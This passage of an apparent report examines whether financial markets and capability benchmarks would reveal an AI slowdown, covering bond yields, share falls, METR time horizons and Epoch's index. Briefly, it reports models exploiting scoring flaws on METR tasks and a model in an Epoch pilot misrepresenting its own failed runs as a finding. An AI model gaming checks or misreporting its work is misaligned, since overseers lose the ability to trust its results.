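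Eventually the higher discount rate can outweigh the higher expected payments. If good news raises Larkspur's expected payments by 20% but also raises the discount rate from 8% to 9%, its value falls by 17%. The fall looks like a bubble bursting, even though the technology is succeeding. Pástor and Veronesi found some support for this in the dot-com years. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq's sensitivity to movements in the whole market doubled and its volatility tripled.

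In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the original code and found that the fall in share prices depends on an artificial assumption. In the simpler version of the model, the economy can adopt the technology only on one date fixed in advance. A little good news just before that date can switch the economy from never adopting the technology to adopting it immediately, which makes the discount rate jump. When firms choose when to adopt, the risk builds up gradually and share prices rise throughout, except under assumptions that Gutierrez and Ready consider implausible. They also found that company profits fell sharply in the dot-com crash, whereas Pástor and Veronesi's explanation implies that expected profits should still have been rising.

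The rational explanation therefore looks weak as an account of real crashes, but Pástor and Veronesi's point about hindsight still holds. Historians study technologies they know succeeded, whereas investors at the time had to allow for the chance that nobody would adopt them.

### Reading beliefs about AI from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay in January 2023 that interest rates are a better guide than share prices to whether investors expect advanced AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases lenders would demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A textbook version of the argument is

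*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* the yearly chance of extinction, *g* the growth in what people consume, and *γ* a measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses its appeal as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, *γ* equal to 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%.

Real interest rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low when the essay appeared, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either such AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, but they found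 similar results using survey data from 89 countries.

Interest rates reveal much less if investors think advanced AI is possible but not certain. Suppose they see a 10% chance that money will be useless in thirty years, because of either extinction or unlimited abundance. A bond that repays then should be worth 10% less today. That discount adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the bond's yearly yield over the thirty years, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary change in the economic outlook. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points, which would be much easier to notice.

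The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings attractive new goods, an extra dollar could remain valuable even to people who are much richer. They would then still want to save, and interest rates need not rise.

High interest rates don't prove that investors expect an AI boom. By October 2026, bond yields had reached their highest level in over 20 years, but *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) attributes this to the Iran war and oil prices. The Federal Reserve was also raising rates to bring down inflation.

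Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to get around this problem by looking at how yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the interest-rate argument, good news about AI should raise yields.

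To see whether chance could explain the fall, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time, after allowing for the many bonds tested. With a 30-day window, the figure is 13%. Another test with different assumptions gives weaker results for both windows.

They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when the date moved closer. In the 15-day window, chance would produce such a large change less than 1% of the time. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

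The first version of the study, which Andrews and Farboodi published in 2025, covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. The new version covers 30 release dates, 16 of them from 2025. Releases came faster that year, and yields also fell around them when they are analyzed alone, though the estimate is less precise. The original result is therefore less likely to have been a fluke.

The meaning of the fall is much less clear. In a simple economic model, it implies that each of the 30 releases lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points in total. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations. AI might enrich people who already own shares while others fear for their wages and buy safe bonds. Or newly rich investors might save most of their gains, which would increase demand for bonds. Kung,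 Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), suggest that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debt. However, the price of insurance against a US government default mostly did not move around the releases, which is some evidence against this last explanation.

The type of model may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. An explanation that applies to AI progress in general would have to account for that difference. Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but researchers cannot yet use that reaction to forecast AI capabilities.

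### Three falls in AI share prices

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which took about $590 billion off its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. A week earlier the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. Investors began to doubt whether AI needed so much capital expenditure.

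The drop followed good news about algorithmic progress. Investors were wrong, at least over the next two years, to assume that cheaper training would reduce spending on compute. The large cloud companies have instead raised their capital expenditure steeply, and Nvidia's market value later passed $5 trillion. Capabilities also kept improving, and by July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

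Nvidia's share price has not responded consistently to AI news in general. Andrews and Farboodi found that it mostly moved no more around model releases than around random dates, regardless of whether the Metaculus forecast date moved closer or further away.

The sell-off of October 2026 centred on companies with large debts. Shares in the specialist cloud provider CoreWeave fell sharply, and the price of insurance against its default rose sharply. According to Ma, investors were worried that trillions of dollars of AI spending would not earn enough. The research firm Gartner had just estimated that owners of AI data centres need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to cover their spending, financing costs and a 12% return.

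Higher interest rates may explain part of the fall. In the Larkspur example, raising the discount rate from 8% to 8.5% reduces the company's value by 18%. The strategist Dan Greenhaus told CNBC that he did not know whether rates had already reached the breaking point or would have to rise another quarter or half a point. He called CoreWeave one of the riskier bets on the AI build-out, but he did not take its troubles as a sign that the wider boom was ending, since the market had reached new highs after every earlier scare. Those recoveries are weak evidence that the boom will survive the next scare.

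Spending plans did not fall with share prices. On 30 October S&P still forecast that Meta's capital expenditure would rise by more than half in 2027. Todd had expected investment to hold up fairly well in a crash, partly because the large cloud companies' revenues do not depend much on the business cycle. Those stable revenues protect investment less now that capital expenditure takes almost all of the companies' operating cash flow. It is too early to know whether the sell-off will reduce spending, because companies had ordered most of the chips arriving this winter before it began.

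Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, when the main US share indexes were at seven-month lows because of worries about AI. The shares rose by as much as 34% when trading opened and closed 17% above the offer price (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the close (Bhuiyan 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). This is less than the $1.5 trillion reported at the offer price, although the offer price was lower, presumably because the earlier figure counted staff awards and other shares that Anthropic had not yet issued.

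| Anthropic's share price | |
|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 |
| Close, 19 November | just over $97 |
| Highest price up to 24 November | $115 |
| Lowest price on 24 November | $75.61 |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 |
| Close, 3 December | $82.79 |
| Close, 4 December | $91.88 |

The prices for 24 November come from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports the close on 4 December and that day's gain of 10.98%, which imply the previous day's close.

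Analysts disagreed about what the fall below the offer price meant. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, quotes one who called it "the real price discovery", while three brokers stayed positive. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. According to the article, investors often see such a fall as a bad sign because banks usually set the offer price below what they expect the shares to trade at. News about capabilities is an unlikely cause, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had appeared only days earlier.

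The fall did not reduce Anthropic's cash for compute, because the company had already sold its shares at $83. A lower price would matter if Anthropic needed to sell more. To raise $50 billion, it would have to issue about 515 million new shares at $97 but 660 million at $75.61, so existing owners would give up a larger part of the company. OpenAI is more exposed, because it needs new money sooner and plans to list its own shares in 2027. But two weeks of trading are weak evidence of the price OpenAI will get, and by 4 December Anthropic's shares had recovered most of their fall from the first day's close.

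### Credit spreads

Lenders get the same repayment whether a company does well or spectacularly well, so they care mainly about whether it will default. That makes the price of debt a better guide to financial strain than the price of shares. A rough rule is

credit spread = yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default.

Larkspur's credit spread was six percentage points. If its lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, that spread would cover a 10% chance of default each year. They probably think the chance is lower, because part of the spread pays them for bearing the risk and for holding a loan that is hard to sell.

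Comparing borrowers shows how far the strain has spread. In October, investors were particularly wary of CoreWeave's unsecured debt, which has no claim on specific chips or buildings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling, but Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and sells it chips. The interest rate on CoreWeave's next large loan would be better evidence. If spreads rose only for companies like CoreWeave, stronger companies could take over much of the construction. A large rise for Amazon and Alphabet would threaten total spending on compute far more.

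Some credit spreads are easy to misread. For example, the interest on the safest loans behind Anthropic's chip leases mostly reflects Broadcom's guarantee. And if Larkspur shut down its research to repay its loans, its credit spread would fall even though it had stopped contributing to AI progress.

Spreads may also react to news about the technology. Andrews and Farboodi found that spreads on the bonds of financially solid American companies rose around the 13 "slower" releases. This could easily be chance, because it was one of many secondary results and many of those companies have little to do with AI. If it holds up, disappointing models would also make borrowing more expensive.

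### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people trade contracts on a specific event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some model reaches a stated score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2028, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 30%. Unlike the return on a share or bond, the contract's payout depends directly on AI capabilities.

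Prediction market prices can be misleading and need adjustment before they can be used as probabilities. A contract that is certain to pay $1 in fourteen years is worth only 34 cents today to someone who wants an 8% annual return, unless the market pays interest on the money tied up in it. If few people trade on a technical question, a small number of confident traders can also set the price.

The wording of the question also matters a lot, as forecasts on Metaculus, which is not a betting market, show. The question that Andrews and Farboodi used asks when a single AI system will meet several criteria, including robotics skills and a demanding conversation test. Its median date moved later around 13 releases. Around those same releases, a second forecast, the chance of human-level AI before 2040, fell only once and rose three times. That chance has been above 95% since autumn 2023, so good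 news can barely raise it.

More specific questions attract fewer forecasters. By June 2026, over 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI, while 344 had forecast the gap between weak general AI and superintelligence, and 144 had forecast when the world economy would grow by 30% in a year.

Markets can also trade conditional contracts, which return everyone's money if a stated condition is not met. Suppose the contract on the Epoch Capabilities Index trades at 70 cents on condition that capital expenditure rises in 2027, and at 50 cents on condition that it falls. The gap of 20 percentage points may overstate how much a fall in spending would reduce the chance of reaching the score. Companies might cut spending because models had stopped improving, and traders would allow for that in the price, so some of the gap would come from bad news about the technology.

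A sharp rise in the Federal Reserve's interest rate would be a better condition, because it has little to do with AI's abilities. If the contract's price were almost the same with and without the rise, traders would presumably expect more expensive borrowing to have little effect on progress. The test would still be imperfect, because a boom in AI investment could lead the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

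## What capability measurements show, and how soon they would reveal a slowdown

A contract on the Epoch Capabilities Index is useful evidence only if the index can distinguish faster progress from slower progress. Share prices change every second and companies publish accounts every quarter, while new records on the index have come about every seven or eight weeks. Different tests of the same model also often give conflicting results.

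### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Individual benchmarks wear out, because models eventually get almost every question right. To follow progress over several years, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks using a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

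1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of about 145. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rises from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a gentler slope, its expected score rises only from 39% to 59%.

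Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the models' scores. It set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful.

The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. The change coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 on 9 November 2026. That score is at the top of the expected range. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, implied about 168 for that date, with a 90% chance that a new record would fall between 164 and 174.

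Five days before that release, Epoch AI changed its method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and lets researchers compare two models directly. Under the new method, for example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. Astra's score has moved more, from 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 in Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive, so the new method may not be the only cause.

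The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of the scale depends on assumptions in the formula, so ten points at the top may not be the same improvement as ten points lower down. It also suggests that the 2024 speed-up could be a measurement artefact. An apparent slowdown could be an artefact too, and would be more convincing if a differently built measure also showed it.

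### METR's time horizon

METR, a research group that tests AI models, has the best-known alternative. It collects software and research tasks and works out how long each one takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper, gives the example of speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip, which takes about eight hours. METR tries the model on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

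Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's view that the leading models probably have a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning they complete half of the tasks that take a person that long, and an 80% horizon of three to four hours. A curve through those two points implies that such a model completes about 93% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 64-hour tasks, though METR has very few tasks long enough to check the second figure.

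METR currently estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a plausible range of 104 to 158 days. That is roughly sevenfold growth a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold. The seven-month doubling time in the *International AI Safety Report* is longer mainly because it averages over six years. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, without any change in the models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

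The two measures agree well on the recent pace. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year therefore equals about 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. The agreement confirms less than it seems to, because both measures rely heavily on programming, which developers have trained their models hard to do.

But METR's time horizon can't currently detect a slowdown among the best models. A model with a 16-hour time horizon today would reach about 114 hours in a year at the present pace and 43 hours at half that pace. Both are far longer than most of METR's tasks, and by January the latest models were already failing few of those tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that METR has often had to guess how long the longest tasks take people. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers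 also judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

The measurements also arrive late. METR may skip a model or test it well after release, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The latest record in the data Poleg charts in *The Task Horizon* is from April 2026.

### Tests on real work

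Customers pay for finished work, so tests that copy real jobs come closer to measuring what supports a developer's revenue. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and count the project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the highest score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

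The score rose about sixfold, from 2.5% to 16.1%, but all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates changes in the underlying skill. Suppose that every project has twenty requirements and that a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. A model that meets 83% of requirements completes about 2.5% of projects, and one that meets 91% completes about 16%. A further rise of only four percentage points, to 95%, would increase the share of projects completed to 36%. Scores could therefore keep rising rapidly for a while after improvement in the underlying skill had slowed.

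Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in October the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. All the results would still have needed revising or redoing. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise in November with six models. None of them, including the two at the top of the capabilities index, met the standard for an Epoch AI employee.

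This doesn't mean progress has stopped. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, average scores could stay flat while AI takes over more of the work.

In another test with a similar result, Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3% of the office tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests would not show that AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained.

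### Cost and speed at a given level of performance

Progress can also mean doing the same work for less money. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or more than threefold a year. Prices have kept falling. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156.2 on the capabilities index in July 2026, matching the model that held the record in February, and OpenAI has since cut Luna's price by 80%.

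New frontier models have also become cheaper and faster. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than its predecessor. It also produces text up to 30% faster, and customers can pay double for another 2.5-fold increase in speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test in about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

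A developer short of money would have good reason to work on cheaper models instead of bigger ones. The highest score on the capabilities index might then stop rising while existing abilities kept getting cheaper, and whether progress had slowed would depend on which of the two a person cared about. Prices would also be an imperfect guide to costs, since a developer that needed cash might charge more for a model even as it became cheaper to run.

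The price per token can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. On the office tasks, the cost of one attempt ranged from about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer output tokens, an improvement that the price per token doesn't reflect. The cost of an acceptable finished task would be a better measure.

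### How long a slowdown would take to show

If progress on the capabilities index halved from 14 points a year to 7, the record after a year would be 7 points lower than without the slowdown. Fable 5.2 raised the record by 5 points in a day, so one release could hide most of that gap.

Epoch AI's prediction range gives a rough idea of how far below the trend line the record could be by chance. At the start of 2027, the bottom of the range will be 3.7 points below the line, and the gap will grow by about 0.1 points a month. The table assumes that the record is exactly on the line when the slowdown begins.

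| Months after the change | Shortfall if the pace halves | Shortfall if progress stops | Shortfall chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 4.9 |

If AI progress stopped completely, capability measurements would leave the range after about three and a half months. If its pace halved, they would take about eight months, and if it slowed by a quarter, more than a year and a half.

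Eight months is an optimistic estimate for detecting a halving in the pace of progress, because new records scatter around any trend and only about half of them would fall below the range by then. Even without a slowdown, one record in twenty should fall below the range by chance, so at seven records a year there is roughly a 30% chance of at least one false alarm annually. Waiting for two low records in a row would reduce that chance to under 2% but would take at least two more months. About a year therefore seems a realistic minimum.

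The record is now well above the trend line, which would delay detection further. If the pace had halved on the day Fable 5.2 came out, the record would not drop below the range until about July 2028. If progress had stopped completely that day, it would take until August 2027. Analysts could detect a slowdown sooner by measuring from 174 instead, but they would have to assume that the jump was real and not partly luck.

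A few months of data can be misleading. Between 7 August and 18 November 2025 the record rose by 0.3 points, when the trend implied 4. Between 9 June and 1 September 2026 it did not rise at all, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers all released new models. In both periods the shortfall was about twice what it would have been if the pace of progress had halved. By 9 November 2026 the record had more than made up for the shortfall.

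The speed-up of 2024 also suggests how soon measurements would reveal a slowdown, since a doubling should be about as easy to spot as a halving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) appeared nineteen months after the first reasoning models. It found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, mostly in mathematics and programming, but could not determine the new rate precisely. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which used earlier data, had estimated that the speed-up began in April 2024, from a pace of 8 points a year. The 2026 paper changed those estimates to September and 6 points.

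Lost funding would also take time to affect models. A large data centre takes one to two years to build, and developers then need months to train and test a model in it, so models released this winter mostly reflect spending decisions from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's largest data centre doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026. Builders had committed the money for that growth well before this autumn's fall in AI shares, so Fable 5.2's record is not evidence that AI progress can withstand such a fall.

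If funding dropped sharply in January 2027 and the pace of progress halved one to two years later, the index would probably not show the slowdown clearly before late 2028, and perhaps not until 2030. Some effects would come sooner. A developer can stop renting short-term compute within months, and good researchers may leave even faster.

A slowdown might also have a purely technical cause. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth in the time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers cannot keep rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Analysts would have to rule this out before blaming a funding shortage for a slowdown that began in 2027.

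### Common ways to misread the results

Benchmarks become less useful for measuring progress as scores approach 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, determines a model's index score to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on that benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. On the original ARC-AGI, the rise in index score from 169 to 174 would add less than half a percentage point to a model's expected score. Results on these benchmarks would therefore level off even if the models kept improving.

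The formula in the new version of the index never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% by itself implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would imply 22. Scores on other benchmarks lower the estimate, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of substitute score still affects the results. The problem will get worse unless harder benchmarks arrive quickly.

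Developers can also train their models for particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, which would have been a record until March, but its real lag may be longer than the four or five months this suggests. A developer struggling to close a funding round would have a strong reason to train for the tests investors follow, so scores might become less reliable just when developers run short of money.

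Higher scores sometimes come from using more compute on each answer. OpenAI's "Pro" versions do this, and they set four of the seven records between October 2025 and June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and the standard GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, a difference equal to about eleven weeks of normal progress. If OpenAI withdrew such versions to save money, the record could rise more slowly even though its research was going as well as before. The latest Remote Labor Index results also depended on using a lot of compute. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that each project could run for up to 24 hours, with a second AI agent criticising the work so that the first could improve it.

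The public index also leaves out models that developers have not released. When experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025, the best model on the index was o3-pro, at 147.5. Financial strain could widen the gap between private and public models if a developer held back a model it couldn't afford to run for millions of users, or narrow it if a developer released a model early because it needed the revenue.

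Finally, a disappointing release from one company is weak evidence about the field as a whole. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored five points below the company's o1, released ten weeks earlier. OpenAI's o3 set a new record seven weeks after GPT-4.5, but before then, anyone following the main GPT series could have thought rapid progress had ended.

### Do finances track technical position?

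OpenAI and Anthropic make a tempting comparison, because one is losing far more money than the other.

| Best public model so far | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 |
| End of June 2025 | 147.5 | 143.0 |
| End of 2025 | 155.1 | 150.0 |
| End of June 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 |
| 10 November 2026 | 169 | 174 |

The November scores come from the new method. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

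Technical position seems at first to follow money, but the timing of Anthropic's rise weakens that impression. OpenAI had almost three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and finished the year five points ahead. Anthropic took the technical lead in June 2026, during its first profitable quarter. Its revenue more than doubled that quarter, but Fable 5, the model that put it ahead, came out only three weeks before the quarter ended. Until then, Anthropic's best public model had scored below even the standard version of OpenAI's.

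Anthropic's customers may have been paying for skill at software engineering, which the overall score hides. Lee found that Fable 5.1 trailed Astra by two points overall but led it by three in software engineering, and engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. If Anthropic had a similar lead in the spring, its revenue was following its technical position in the field where customers spend most. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in November. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design and law, but thought it was bad at software engineering.

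OpenAI's losses have not visibly harmed its models so far. It retook the record with GPT-6 Astra in the autumn and drew level with Anthropic again about a week after losing it. Because spending affects releases only after a delay, this is weak evidence about how OpenAI would perform after a year or two of real financial strain.

Large losses can accompany better models, because research spending produces both. If a developer cut that spending, its finances would improve while its models fell behind.

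Spending alone doesn't put a company in the lead. Meta is one of the largest spenders on data centres, but its Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2 in August, about what OpenAI had reached eight months earlier. Moonshot, a far smaller company, had scored two points higher than Meta's model in July, though training for benchmarks may explain part of the difference.

More compute may still explain some of Anthropic's gains. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and Anthropic closed an eight-point gap over the same period. Revenue from good models paid for part of that compute, and investors impressed by the models paid for much of the rest, so causation probably runs both ways.

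Anthropic's share sale will not show which effect is stronger. If Anthropic pulls ahead in 2028, the extra money might be the reason, or investors might have backed the developer that was going to win anyway. A better test would be a developer that lost funding through no fault of its own, perhaps because its main lender failed. If its models fell behind those of similar rivals one or two years later, that would suggest that the lost funding was the cause, though it would be only one case.

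## How far capability growth depends on spending

Capability tests would probably take a year or more to reveal a slowdown, so estimating the effect of lost funding sooner requires a model of how money turns into progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built one around METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They concluded that the time horizon grows in proportion to the compute that developers use for research, so if that compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

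### The steps from compute to time horizon

Training a better model takes either more compute or better algorithms. Let *C* be the compute in a training run and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms, defined so that doubling *A* helps as much as doubling *C*. The time horizon *Y* depends on the two multiplied together:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

Suppose that each extra 1% of *A* × *C* lengthens the time horizon by *γ*%. On a logarithmic scale, where the growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, this means

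growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*).

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which use compute *E*. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

yearly gain in *A* = constant × *E*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and *β* measures how much harder discovery becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* divided by *A*^*β*. That growth rate can stay constant only if *E*^*λ* and *A*^*β* grow equally fast, which gives

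growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*.

If a developer divides its research compute between training and experiments in steady proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total. Putting the pieces together gives

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. With these numbers, ten times as much training compute lengthens the time horizon 2.8-fold if algorithms stay the same. Ten times as much research compute of both kinds lengthens it 7.7-fold, once the added compute has had time to improve algorithms. So about half of the growth comes directly from bigger training runs and half from better algorithms.

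The argument relies on the steady growth of both research compute and the time horizon between 2019 and 2025. It also depends on the assumption that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up research on a fixed number of chips.

### A test on two families of models

Outsiders can test the claim that *γ* is constant. Developers often release several sizes of a model trained with the same methods, so *A* stays fixed while *C* varies. If *γ* is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should show a straight line for each model family, with the same slope for every family.

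Whitfill and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. The fit was 0.906, where 1 is perfect. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which is an inefficient way to use a larger model. Correcting for this raised the fit to 0.949.

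This is decent evidence for the training half of the model, but it comes from only two families of AI models, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The test can't show where better methods come from, which is the other half, because it compares AI models trained with identical methods. Combining the measured slope with past growth in time horizons gives an estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year, with a plausible range of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

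### Near and distant milestones

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2029 if the old trend continued, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. The delay for 80% reliability would be seven years, because more of the progress needed would happen during the slowdown.

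The delays grow if each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, as the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen lines might suggest. AI models would then reach 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

Models have already overtaken that forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update used much longer tasks than before and found that the best models can now complete about a working week's work, with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months. Even the old trend of doubling every seven months had implied that models would not complete week-long tasks before late 2027.

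The miss also undermines the model's assumption that the time horizon grows steadily. In January, METR had already estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 109 days using its older tasks. Compute growth would have had to roughly double to explain this speed-up, and the spending figures show no sign that it did. Part of the speed-up may be temporary, if it came from the shift of compute into reinforcement learning described in *METR Time Horizons*.

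The model's prediction of what would happen if compute growth changed could still be right. Suppose the time horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and that halving compute growth lengthens the doubling time to 7.2 months.

| Task length at 50% reliability | Present pace | Compute growth halves now | Compute growth halves in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
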